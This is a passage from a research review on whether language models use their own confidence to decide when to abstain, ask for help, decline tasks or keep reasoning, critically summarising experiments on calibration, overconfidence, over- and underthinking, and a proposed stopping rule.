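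Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% at the strongest setting for low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest setting for high confidence. It answered nearly three times as many questions at the high-confidence setting as at the low-confidence one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra abstentions under low confidence therefore removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

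Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence, or it might have changed the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The researchers separated these possibilities with mediation analysis, which divides an intervention's effect among the routes it might take. For each route, the method multiplies two estimates: how much the intervention changes an intermediate quantity, and how much that quantity changes the outcome when the intervention is held constant.

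For the confidence route, the intermediate quantity was the rise in the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. One unit of steering increased this quantity by 0.11, and each unit of the quantity lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Through this route, one unit of steering therefore lowered the log-odds by 0.55 (calculated from unrounded values), which is 67% of the total reduction of 0.82. Changes in the rule accounted for another 26%.

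The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. The intermediate quantity measures the change in the gap between these two probabilities, so its strong link with abstention follows almost by definition. The researchers also chose the steering vector's examples partly by how probable abstaining was, so the vector may represent readiness to abstain as well as confidence in an answer. The experiment does show that a small internal change in a direction linked to confidence can produce a large change in abstention, but it is less clear that confidence alone was responsible.

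### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, each model received an instruction to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the confidence measured in phase 1 still predicted which questions a model would answer. But no model followed the instruction exactly. The last column of the table shows the instructed threshold at which each model abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, this would be 80%.

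| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in phase 2 | Instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |

GPT-4o abstained much too readily. According to the fitted curve, at 54% confidence it would abstain half the time even when the prompt set the threshold at zero. DeepSeek was close to 80% on average, but its choices changed only gradually with the threshold. At 80% confidence, it would abstain about 27% of the time when told to answer at any confidence above 36%.

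Abstaining too readily broke the instruction, but it was not necessarily a poor choice. In this phase, abstaining meant asking an "oracle" model for advice. The prompt said that the oracle knew all the correct answers and set no penalty for asking, so if the only goal was to get the right answer, the best strategy was to ask every time.

Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. For Gemma's main results, the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and selected the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%.

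Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the analysis accounted for token probabilities. In a separate prompt, each model saw its phase 1 answer and rated its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

The researchers then examined Gemma's activations just before it answered. A probe could predict both kinds of confidence from them, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). Information about correctness in the activations, beyond what the two confidence measures captured, did not help predict abstention. Gemma's abstentions therefore followed its confidence even when that confidence was mistaken, so overconfidence can affect whether it answers.

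### Accepting and declining work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured this effect on programming tasks. They first gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Before starting each task, the model estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. The researchers turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before giving the estimate.

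Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most were still better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and somewhat better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but this was not generally true of other models.

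In the second experiment, models could accept or decline contracts for similar tasks. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining earned nothing. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts, and it could see its earlier decisions and their results. Half of the contracts were for tasks that all the original models had solved and half for tasks that all of them had failed. If $a_s$ is the share of solvable contracts a model accepts and $a_u$ the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract in dollars is

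$$\tfrac{1}{2}a_s - \tfrac{1}{2}a_u.$$

Accepting everything earns zero, as does declining everything. A model that perfectly predicted its success would earn $0.50 per contract.

The models differed in how they responded to failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, though they got only slightly better at telling the two apart.

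An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 85% on all the others. It accepts a contract when its confidence is at least 80%, so it accepts everything and earns nothing. After several failures, it lowers the two figures to 90% and 75%. It now accepts only the first group and earns an average of 0.35 − 0.15 = $0.20 per contract offered. Its average confidence has fallen from 90% to 82.5%, which is still above its true success rate of 50%. Its AUROC is 0.70 before and after, because the order of the tasks has not changed. The model already had useful information about which tasks it could solve, but this information did not affect its choices while both confidence figures were above 80%.

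Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions. The researchers then used the thresholds to calculate how much each model appeared to value different amounts of profit. Every model appeared to prefer more profit to less and to be averse to risk. The researchers concluded that the decisions were approximately rational and that the main problem was the inflated estimates.

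This is a fairly weak test of rationality. A model that accepts almost every contract will fit a very low threshold whether or not it uses its confidence. The test also allows any threshold, although the researchers told the models to maximise profit. When success earns as much as failure loses, a model that maximises expected profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. Many of the models declined contracts to which they had given better odds than that. This may be risk aversion, as the researchers conclude, but they had also told the models to decline any contract on which they were "not confident". Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, and may have chosen "yes" or "no" to fit the estimate.

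The caution was useful, whatever its cause, because the models were overconfident and a threshold above 50% led them to decline contracts they would have failed. Following the profit rule exactly would probably have made several of them worse off in this experiment.

The third experiment tracked how confidence changed during longer tasks. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. They could use up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventual success. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they eventually solved, so discrimination improved at first. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on the tasks they failed, and by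 the later steps discrimination was worse than at the start. The two reasoning models from each company did no better than the others.

This experiment did not test whether the models would act on their confidence estimates, because they could not give up or hand over a task. For the Sonnet models, the best time to use those estimates to decide whether to hand a task to a stronger solver was soon after they had started, before their confidence had risen on the failing attempts.

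### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

Declining a contract was free, but most slow strategies cost something. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested how models respond to that cost. They gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, and a wrong one earned 0. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy $a$, a fixed fee $c_0$ and a deduction $w$ for waiting. On the decision rule, a model should consult the expert when its chance of being right alone, $p$, satisfies

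$$p < a - c_0 - w.$$

The researchers estimated $p$ from each model's corrected token probabilities, using a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert. They then tested 54 combinations of accuracy, fee and deduction, with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

With the largest deduction for asking the expert, 1.5 points, a model that asked scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer without help scored 0, so asking was never worthwhile, however unsure the model was. All seven models still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. The table compares the models' behaviour with what the rule required.

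| Condition | What the rule required | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction raised from 0 to 0.1 | Ask less, by 10.1 to 15.6 points | From 0.6 points less to 14.4 more |
| Expert accuracy raised from 60% to 95%, with no costs | Ask more, by 42.0 to 72.4 points | From 4.3 points less to 5.6 more |
| Deduction of 0.8 | Never ask | Asked 20.3% to 96.2% of the time |
| Deduction of 1.5 | Never ask | Asked 20.8% to 94.1% of the time |

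The models did use their confidence. With no waiting deduction, they asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the tenth of questions on which they were least confident, and on 0% to 52.0% of the tenth on which they were most confident. But they gave little weight to the expert's accuracy or the penalty for consulting it. As a result, they used the slow strategy too often, whereas overconfidence in a quick answer would lead them to use it too rarely. Someone who saw only how often these models asked for help might conclude that they were underconfident, but training them to be more confident would not correct the main fault.

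In tests without any questions to answer, the models identified the cost and picked the larger of two numbers almost perfectly, so they could read the numbers they were ignoring. When they had to work out which action had the higher expected score from the accuracies and the cost, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the same action would have been right 50% of the time. When the prompt gave both expected scores, the models were right 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. The difficulty was therefore mainly in combining the numbers, which these models had to do without writing out any working.

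Three models answered science questions less accurately when they were given the result of that calculation, in a table with their confidence and the expected score for consulting. The accuracy of their own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the original version of the test. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect, so the extra length was not the main cause.

Wording seems to explain some of the behaviour. When no points were at stake, telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the seven ask more often, by up to 23.0 percentage points. Mentioning a wait or a charge may draw attention to the option of asking, but the experiments don't establish this.

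The choice of models could exaggerate the problem. The main experiment by You and colleagues included only models that asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free and 80% accurate. In a wider test of 46 models from nine developers, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time at the highest cost, and 16 asked more than half the time, so the failure is common but not universal. The wider test also used different reply formats for different models, which makes it a poor guide to which model is best.

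Fine-tuning reduced regret by 59% to 87% on new questions with accuracies and costs like those in training. But it made the models' choices less consistent when the researchers changed the expert's accuracy and the cost together so that the value of asking stayed the same. Inconsistency rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31.

### When the penalty changes

Even when refusing carries no penalty, whether a model should answer depends partly on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, kept the questions the same and varied the points for right and wrong answers, while refusals always scored zero. Three models from 2024 answered GPQA, a graduate-level science test, under six scoring schemes.

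When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, a model had to be about 89% confident to justify answering. The models got only 52% to 57% of these questions right when they had to answer, yet they refused only 5% to 22% when they had the choice. In the most extreme scheme, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They also refused up to 6% of the time when even a random guess had a positive expected score. They refused more often as the penalty rose, but the increase was much too small.

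Overconfidence cannot fully explain why the models answered too often under high penalties, because under the most extreme scheme refusing was at least as good as answering at any confidence. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. They calculated the expected score of answering in only 4 of 100 sampled responses, all correctly, and otherwise relied on a general impression of the risk. Failing to act on confidence can also make a model too cautious. In one response, the model stated 95% confidence but judged the 8-point penalty too great to risk an answer, although answering had an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

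The same models did much better on a gambling problem with identical payoffs. A prize was in one of four boxes, and the model could open one or decline. The models calculated the expected score in 95 of 100 sampled responses, and they refused bad gambles 93% to 100% of the time. They could therefore do the calculation but rarely did it when they also had a science question to answer. The gamble was also easier because the prompt made the chance of success plain, so the models didn't have to estimate their own.

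Dividing the task into three separate prompts improved the models' scores. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally saw the scoring scheme and decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points on GPQA, the average score of six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31 per question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt raised the average only to −3.43. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate prompts.

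Even with separate prompts, all six models scored below zero on GPQA, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 89% of the submitted answers were right. Inflated confidence probably caused much of the remaining loss. The second prompt showed the model its own answer, which may have inflated its confidence further through choice-supportive bias.

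### Delegating without stating confidence

Asking for a confidence estimate may change what a model does next. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, by Christopher Ackerman, avoids this with a game in which the model never states its confidence. The model can answer each question or delegate it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt includes an invented earlier round that shows how often the teammate was correct. If a model uses its own confidence, it should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

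Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on multiple-choice and short-answer questions about science and general knowledge. He compared their decisions to answer or delegate each question with whether they had answered it correctly in an earlier test. He also controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, because a model could delegate long or technical questions without using any signal about its own knowledge. Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong than ones they had got right, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. But the strongest partial correlation was 0.3, so correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation in decisions that the visible signs left unexplained.

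A model could act consistently on its confidence even if that confidence were a poor guide to correctness. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with the entropy of the model's token probabilities in the earlier test. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several options. Its partial correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which fits the DeepMind finding that behaviour follows confidence more closely than correctness. Even in that model, entropy explained only about a quarter of the variation in delegation that remained after the controls.

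Habits from post-training may account for part of the gap. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate that had been right every time. OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering in all but one of 16 tests, and the bias was strongest in GPT-5. A model with this habit may judge its chances accurately and still choose the fast strategy.

The confidence signal may also have changed between the test and the game. When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given in the test, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change. If the answers varied this much, the confidence probably did too. Some of the apparent failure to use self-knowledge may therefore come from a difference between the confidence Ackerman measured and the confidence the model had when it chose.

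### Why the results differ

All of these experiments named the alternative in the prompt and told the model how to choose it. Even then, Llama 3.1 70B rarely abstained, and Gemma followed a threshold only under some wordings. In ordinary use, the prompt often doesn't mention searching or reasoning for longer, so a model that could do either has to start the slow strategy itself. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* found no reliable link between low confidence and longer reasoning. This is compatible with the DeepMind experiments, because confidence can guide a model's choice between options given in the prompt without leading it to look for other options on its own.

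How much a model loses by choosing the alternative also matters. In the DeepMind and contract experiments, declining carried no penalty and the stakes were the same for every question, so a model only had to compare its confidence with a cut-off. In the help-seeking and penalty experiments, the right cut-off depended on the numbers in the prompt, and the models adjusted theirs far too little. They seem better at ranking questions by how unsure they are than at working out how much doubt justifies a given loss.

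How a model learns about a teammate's or expert's accuracy may also affect whether it delegates. Nearly all the models Ackerman tested delegated more to a better teammate, but those tested by You and colleagues hardly responded to the expert's accuracy. Ackerman's prompt showed the teammate's results question by question, while the prompt used by You and colleagues gave the expert's accuracy as a percentage. No experiment has compared the two formats directly, and the studies used different models.

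Deliberation can help a model combine numbers into a good decision, but the model may use it only to work on the question, not to decide whether to answer. The DeepMind and help-seeking experiments allowed only a single digit as a reply, which left no room for written arithmetic. On the gambling problem, models that could write out their reasoning chose almost perfectly. The same models could also reason in writing on GPQA, but they nearly always omitted the calculation needed to decide whether to answer.

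A simple rule outside the model can account for the penalties instead. You et al. tested this with eight models on 2,000 general-knowledge questions, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the expert. They kept both models' answers fixed and changed only the choice between them. Choosing the source with the higher expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. The gain therefore came from accounting for the penalties, not from better confidence estimates.

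That rule used confidence that the researchers had already corrected, and applying it to uncorrected confidence could do harm. In the contract experiment, an outside rule that accepted every contract with a stated chance of success above 50% would have removed the models' caution without correcting their inflated estimates, so they would have accepted more contracts that they would fail.

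## Skipping deliberation or ending it too early

Deliberation is the most readily available slow strategy, because a model can start it without a tool, an expert or a second model. The model may skip deliberation when it would have helped, stop before finding its mistake, or keep reasoning when more text can't improve the answer. Overconfidence in a quick or half-finished answer could cause the first two errors. The third could come from overestimating the benefit of further thought, or from having too little confidence in a correct answer.

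Skipping deliberation or ending it early doesn't by itself show that a model was confident. Developers train models to write less because tokens cost money. Many products also cap the length of the reasoning, and users can switch it off. A five-word answer looks the same whether the model was sure or its training rewarded short output. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to change the model's confidence while holding the pressures on length constant.

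### Answering with no deliberation

A test for overconfidence would let the model choose between answering immediately and reasoning first, and record how confident it is beforehand on each question. If overconfidence is the cause, the model should skip reasoning mainly where its confidence is inflated, and lowering that confidence should make it reason more often. The DeepMind study of abstention did something similar by steering Gemma's activations. If training for brevity is the cause, the model should skip reasoning about equally often at every level of confidence, and lowering its confidence should change little. The model makes no such choice when a user or vendor has switched reasoning off.

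Most evidence on skipped deliberation comes from models whose reasoning was switched on or off for them. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of hard problems and a set of simple questions, so a model can't score well by always reasoning at length or by never doing so.

To build the hard set, they started with 100 kinds of reasoning puzzle and several mathematics tests. They kept those on which a very small model with reasoning on (Qwen3-1.7B) beat a far larger one with reasoning off (Qwen3-235B) by more than 10 percentage points. That left 550 puzzles of 11 kinds, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 competition mathematics problems. The score on this set is plain accuracy.

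The simple set has 133 easy mathematics problems and 1,327 questions on 72 subjects, which Llama-4-Maverick generated. The researchers kept a generated question only if eight further answers from the same model all matched the reference answer. On this set, a correct answer that uses $k$ reasoning tokens earns

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{1000}\right),$$

and a wrong one earns nothing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays close to the lower one. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, all released by October 2025. The table shows some of them.

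| Model | Reasoning mode | Reasoning tokens, simple set | Accuracy, simple set | Score after token penalty | Accuracy, hard set | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0 | 95.3% | 95.3 | 9.8% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 0 | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 0 | 97.4% | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
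| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 706 | 99.3% | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | On | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| o3 | On | 235 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

On the hard set, turning reasoning on raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 26 points and Qwen3-235B's by 37. Some of this difference comes from how the puzzles were selected, at least for Qwen, because the set includes only puzzles on which reasoning helped. Models could also still write text before answering when reasoning was off. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2,229 tokens per hard problem with reasoning off and 14,035 with it on.

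The benchmark doesn't measure confidence, so it can show that too little reasoning does harm but not why a model would reason too little. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six pairings of a reasoning model with a method for making it more concise, and accuracy on the hard set fell in five. With L1, which adds a length term to the training reward, Qwen3-8B used 65% fewer tokens on hard problems and its accuracy fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was AdaptThink, which cut another model's reasoning on simple questions by 82% and raised its accuracy on hard ones by 1.8 points. Pressure to be brief is therefore a credible cause of underthinking, although such training could also have changed the models' confidence, and nobody tested whether it did.

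### Deliberating when it adds nothing

On simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a 1-metre steel rod, Qwen3-235B wrote an average of 1,632 reasoning tokens and was 1.4 points more accurate than with reasoning off. Under the decision rule, this reasoning is worthwhile only if the tokens cost less than 1.4% of the value of a correct answer. The benchmark penalises the reasoning much more harshly, and the size of the penalty depends on the choice of 1,000 tokens as the limit. With a limit of 10,000, Qwen3-235B would score roughly 80 on the simple set instead of 14.6.

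If misjudged confidence caused the extra reasoning, models should reason longer when they have more doubt about their first answer or expect more improvement from further thought. But length seems to depend partly on superficial features of the question. Models wrote more when the answer was a number, even if the question asked for a simple fact, and four of the five models examined gained no accuracy from the extra length. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning on simple questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy. This looks more like habit than a considered response to doubt, but extra options might also make a model less sure, so distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring confidence.

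Needless reasoning can also do harm. Aggarwal and colleagues describe cases in which a model found the right answer early but kept reasoning, introduced conflicting information and ended with a wrong answer.

### Stopping with part of the answer

A researcher could test whether overconfidence ends deliberation too soon by interrupting the reasoning at regular intervals and asking the model for a confidence estimate. If confidence controls stopping, the model should be more likely to stop as its confidence rises, regardless of how long it has been reasoning. Under a fixed token budget, the stops would cluster at one length, often mid-step. A model trained for brevity would tend to stop early even when unsure. The researcher would also have to make the model continue past its stopping point, because a stop is premature only if more reasoning would have improved the answer enough to justify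 the extra tokens.

Problems with several solutions make unfinished work easy to see. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuSoBench, a benchmark in which models have to list every solution. One task is to find all the course timetables that avoid clashes between classes, teachers and rooms. The other is to find every subset of a list of integers that adds up to a target. An algorithm found all the solutions to each problem, so the researchers could calculate recall, the share of them that the model found.

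One study compared three models prompted to reason briefly (Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) with three that reason at length (Qwen3-8B with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini). After listing its solutions, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The models that reasoned briefly typically reported high confidence after finding only a small share of the solutions, and the average gap between their confidence and their recall, the percentage of solutions found, was above 78 points for all three. Long reasoning reduced the gap by at least 18 points. It fell below 10 for o4-mini but stayed above 56 for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. As the number of solutions grew, the models that reasoned briefly remained just as confident while their recall fell, whereas those that reasoned at length became less confident.

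These figures depend on interpreting the model's confidence as confidence that its list is complete. If the confidence applies only to the timetables it listed, the figures overstate its overconfidence.

Two further experiments suggest that the models could have found more solutions. When a model that had reasoned briefly received the prompt "Wait, there may be other solutions", its recall and precision both improved. In the other, Guan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 32 times with thinking on and combined the different answers. Recall on the timetables rose from 10% to 50%. On the integer task, however, the share of listed answers that were correct fell from 86% to 73%.

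Guan and colleagues explain the early stop with their cognitive-rigidity hypothesis. They hypothesize that the reasoning converges too soon on a narrow set of paths, which makes the model overconfident. As evidence, they measured attention entropy, or how widely a model spreads its attention over the preceding text, in Qwen3-8B. Entropy was higher with long reasoning than with short reasoning in the middle layers, but lower in the last layers. This fits the hypothesis but only weakly supports it, because spreading attention over many words doesn't necessarily mean that the model is considering many solutions.

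The behavioural evidence is also mixed. When asked to reconsider, the models that reasoned briefly found almost no new solutions (at most 0.27% on the study's measure), and those that reasoned at length found few (at most 3.03%). Rigidity should also make errors persist, but DeepSeek-V3, which reasoned briefly, corrected 98.9% of its errors on the timetables, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. Because the models reported their confidence only after finishing, the study doesn't show that confidence made them stop. Early convergence could have caused both the short list and the high confidence.

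### How deliberation changes confidence

A model's confidence may change as it reasons, which makes it harder to use confidence as a signal to stop. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models the questions in MMLU twice, first requesting only the letter of the answer and then asking for at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised every model's token-probability confidence, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of that difference is expected, since confidence in right answers was already higher and had less room to rise.

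ECE worsened in five of the seven models and improved slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy also rose. Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions on which a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on these questions cannot change, so any change in ECE must come from confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

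This probably happens because a model predicts the answer letter from both the question and its own reasoning. After reasoning that favors option B, "B" is the natural next token, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In one example, the model had to choose the option that was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning wrongly listed the correct option, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom. The model still chose that option, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

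Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found the opposite effect with stated confidence. They compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a model called R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although both were right about 72% of the time. (The count of 33 may need correcting. In the paper's main results, two different reasoning models have identical figures in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

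The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The ordinary models in Yoon and colleagues' experiment also reasoned step by step, but more briefly and without backtracking. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level, the reasoning models were steadily better calibrated the longer they had reasoned. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on one set of questions their confidence was most accurate before they had reasoned at all. This is consistent with the findings of Fu and colleagues, whose models also reasoned briefly.

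An editing experiment suggests that reasoning improves calibration because of its content. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and reversals from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, leaving only the parts that supported its final answer. When the model read the edited version, its accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, but its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning. Removing the passages where the model discussed its own confidence had much less effect. Showing ordinary models three examples of reasoning that considered alternatives also improved their calibration.

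More reasoning of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Adding "Wait" to make the reasoning models continue did not reliably improve their calibration further. Mei and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort improved calibration on average but raised confidence on questions the models kept getting wrong. Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise during long coding tasks that ended in failure.

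*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites this as evidence that too much reasoning makes calibration worse. But the task was to predict how confident climate scientists and cancer researchers were in various claims. A model that overestimates the scientists' certainty may still judge its own answers well, so the result is only indirect evidence.

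### Lock-in and a proposed stopping rule

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that reasoning improves calibration up to some length and then makes it worse. In their lock-in model, a language model first settles on a hypothesis. Each later token depends on that hypothesis and on the text so far, so text that supports the hypothesis becomes more likely as the reasoning grows. Confidence rises with the consistency of the text, while accuracy depends only on whether the first hypothesis was right. If 60% of first hypotheses are right and average confidence rises from 60% to 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 30 percentage points.

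The lock-in model could explain why calibration gets worse, but not why it would improve first, because it doesn't allow reasoning to correct a mistake. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models revise their hypotheses.

The experiment used 47 questions designed to lead a model into a mistake. Only Llama 3.1 8B answered with all four amounts of reasoning. Average confidence in the table is the published accuracy plus the published gap.

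| Reasoning | Accuracy | Gap | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest with no reasoning and narrowest with the most, the opposite of the paper's main claim. Average confidence did rise by about 3 points, but it started so high that it had little room to move. Every reported expected calibration error (ECE) is smaller than the corresponding overall gap. This is impossible if both were calculated from the same answers, because opposite errors don't cancel in ECE as they do in the overall gap. The researchers could use only 574 of 1,368 replies, because the rest lacked a readable answer or confidence. If models gave more unreadable replies when they were unsure,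 the measured overconfidence is too high.

Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a stopping rule, CABStop. At regular points, the system asks for the model's current answer and its confidence $\hat{p}_t$. It then generates several continuations, for example five, and calculates the share $a_t$ that reach the same answer. It stops and returns the current answer as soon as

$$\hat{p}_t - a_t > \delta,$$

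where $\delta$ is a tolerance, with 0.10 as the suggested starting value. With five continuations, a model that is more than 90% confident stops as soon as one of them disagrees.

The paper reports no test of the rule, which has a basic problem. CABStop returns the current answer when confidence is high and agreement is low, but that combination is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Stopping there makes sense only if further reasoning can't correct mistakes, yet in the paper's own experiment accuracy was 28 points higher with heavy reasoning than with none. When confidence and agreement are both high, as on an easy question, the rule keeps the model reasoning until it reaches the maximum length. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that the rule also fails when every continuation gives the same wrong answer.

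### A reasoning trace that stops too early

A model's confidence can rise and fall within a single chain of reasoning. In an example reported by Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen answered "Cleisthenes" to a history question. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again when it rejected him. The answer was right throughout, so stopping early would have done no harm.

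The following invented trace illustrates such a case. The question is how many days there were in 1900, and the system stops the reasoning once confidence reaches 0.90.

| Step | Reasoning added | Answer if stopped here | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A year has 365 days, or 366 if it is a leap year. | 365 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Leap years are divisible by 4, and so is 1900. | 366 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1896 and 1904 were leap years, which fits. | 366 | 0.93 |
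| 4 | But there is a special rule for century years. | 366 | 0.62 |
| 5 | They are leap years only if divisible by 400, and 1900 isn't. | 365 | 0.97 |

The system stops after step 3 and returns 366, which is wrong. Step 3 raised the confidence without adding useful evidence, because 1896 and 1904 are leap years under both the simple rule and the full one.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each reasoning step subtracts 0.04. If the model's confidence is 0.93, two more steps appear to add at most 0.07 to its expected score, less than the 0.08 they subtract, so stopping looks sensible. But if the model is right in only 70% of such cases, and two more steps would raise that to 95%, stopping loses 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. Requiring a confidence of 0.95 before stopping would have let the model find its mistake, but it would also prolong the reasoning on every question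 where 0.93 was justified.

CABStop might return the same wrong answer here. If three of five continuations from step 3 also reached 366, agreement would be 0.60 and the gap 0.33, so the rule would stop.

A limit of three steps would produce the same output as the confidence threshold. A researcher could distinguish them by deleting step 3 and letting the model continue. With the threshold, confidence would still be 0.86, so the model would keep reasoning, apply the century rule and answer 365. With the limit, the model would stop one step later, after mentioning a special rule, and still answer 366.

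### Registering difficulty and spending effort well

Models do respond to difficulty. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome. With few variables, the models usually checked every possible pair. With more variables, they tended to use each observation to eliminate pairs. The researchers say this shift didn't require a training reward for saving computation. Another language model classified the methods, and its labels agreed with human labels 86% of the time. The size of the puzzle and the number of observations explained only about 16% of the variation in method.

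Recognising that a problem is hard doesn't ensure that extra effort is useful. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyses published data from people and six open reasoning models. It separates "difficulty registration", or sensitivity to how hard a problem is, from "deliberation allocation", or how further work is distributed once the difficulty appears.

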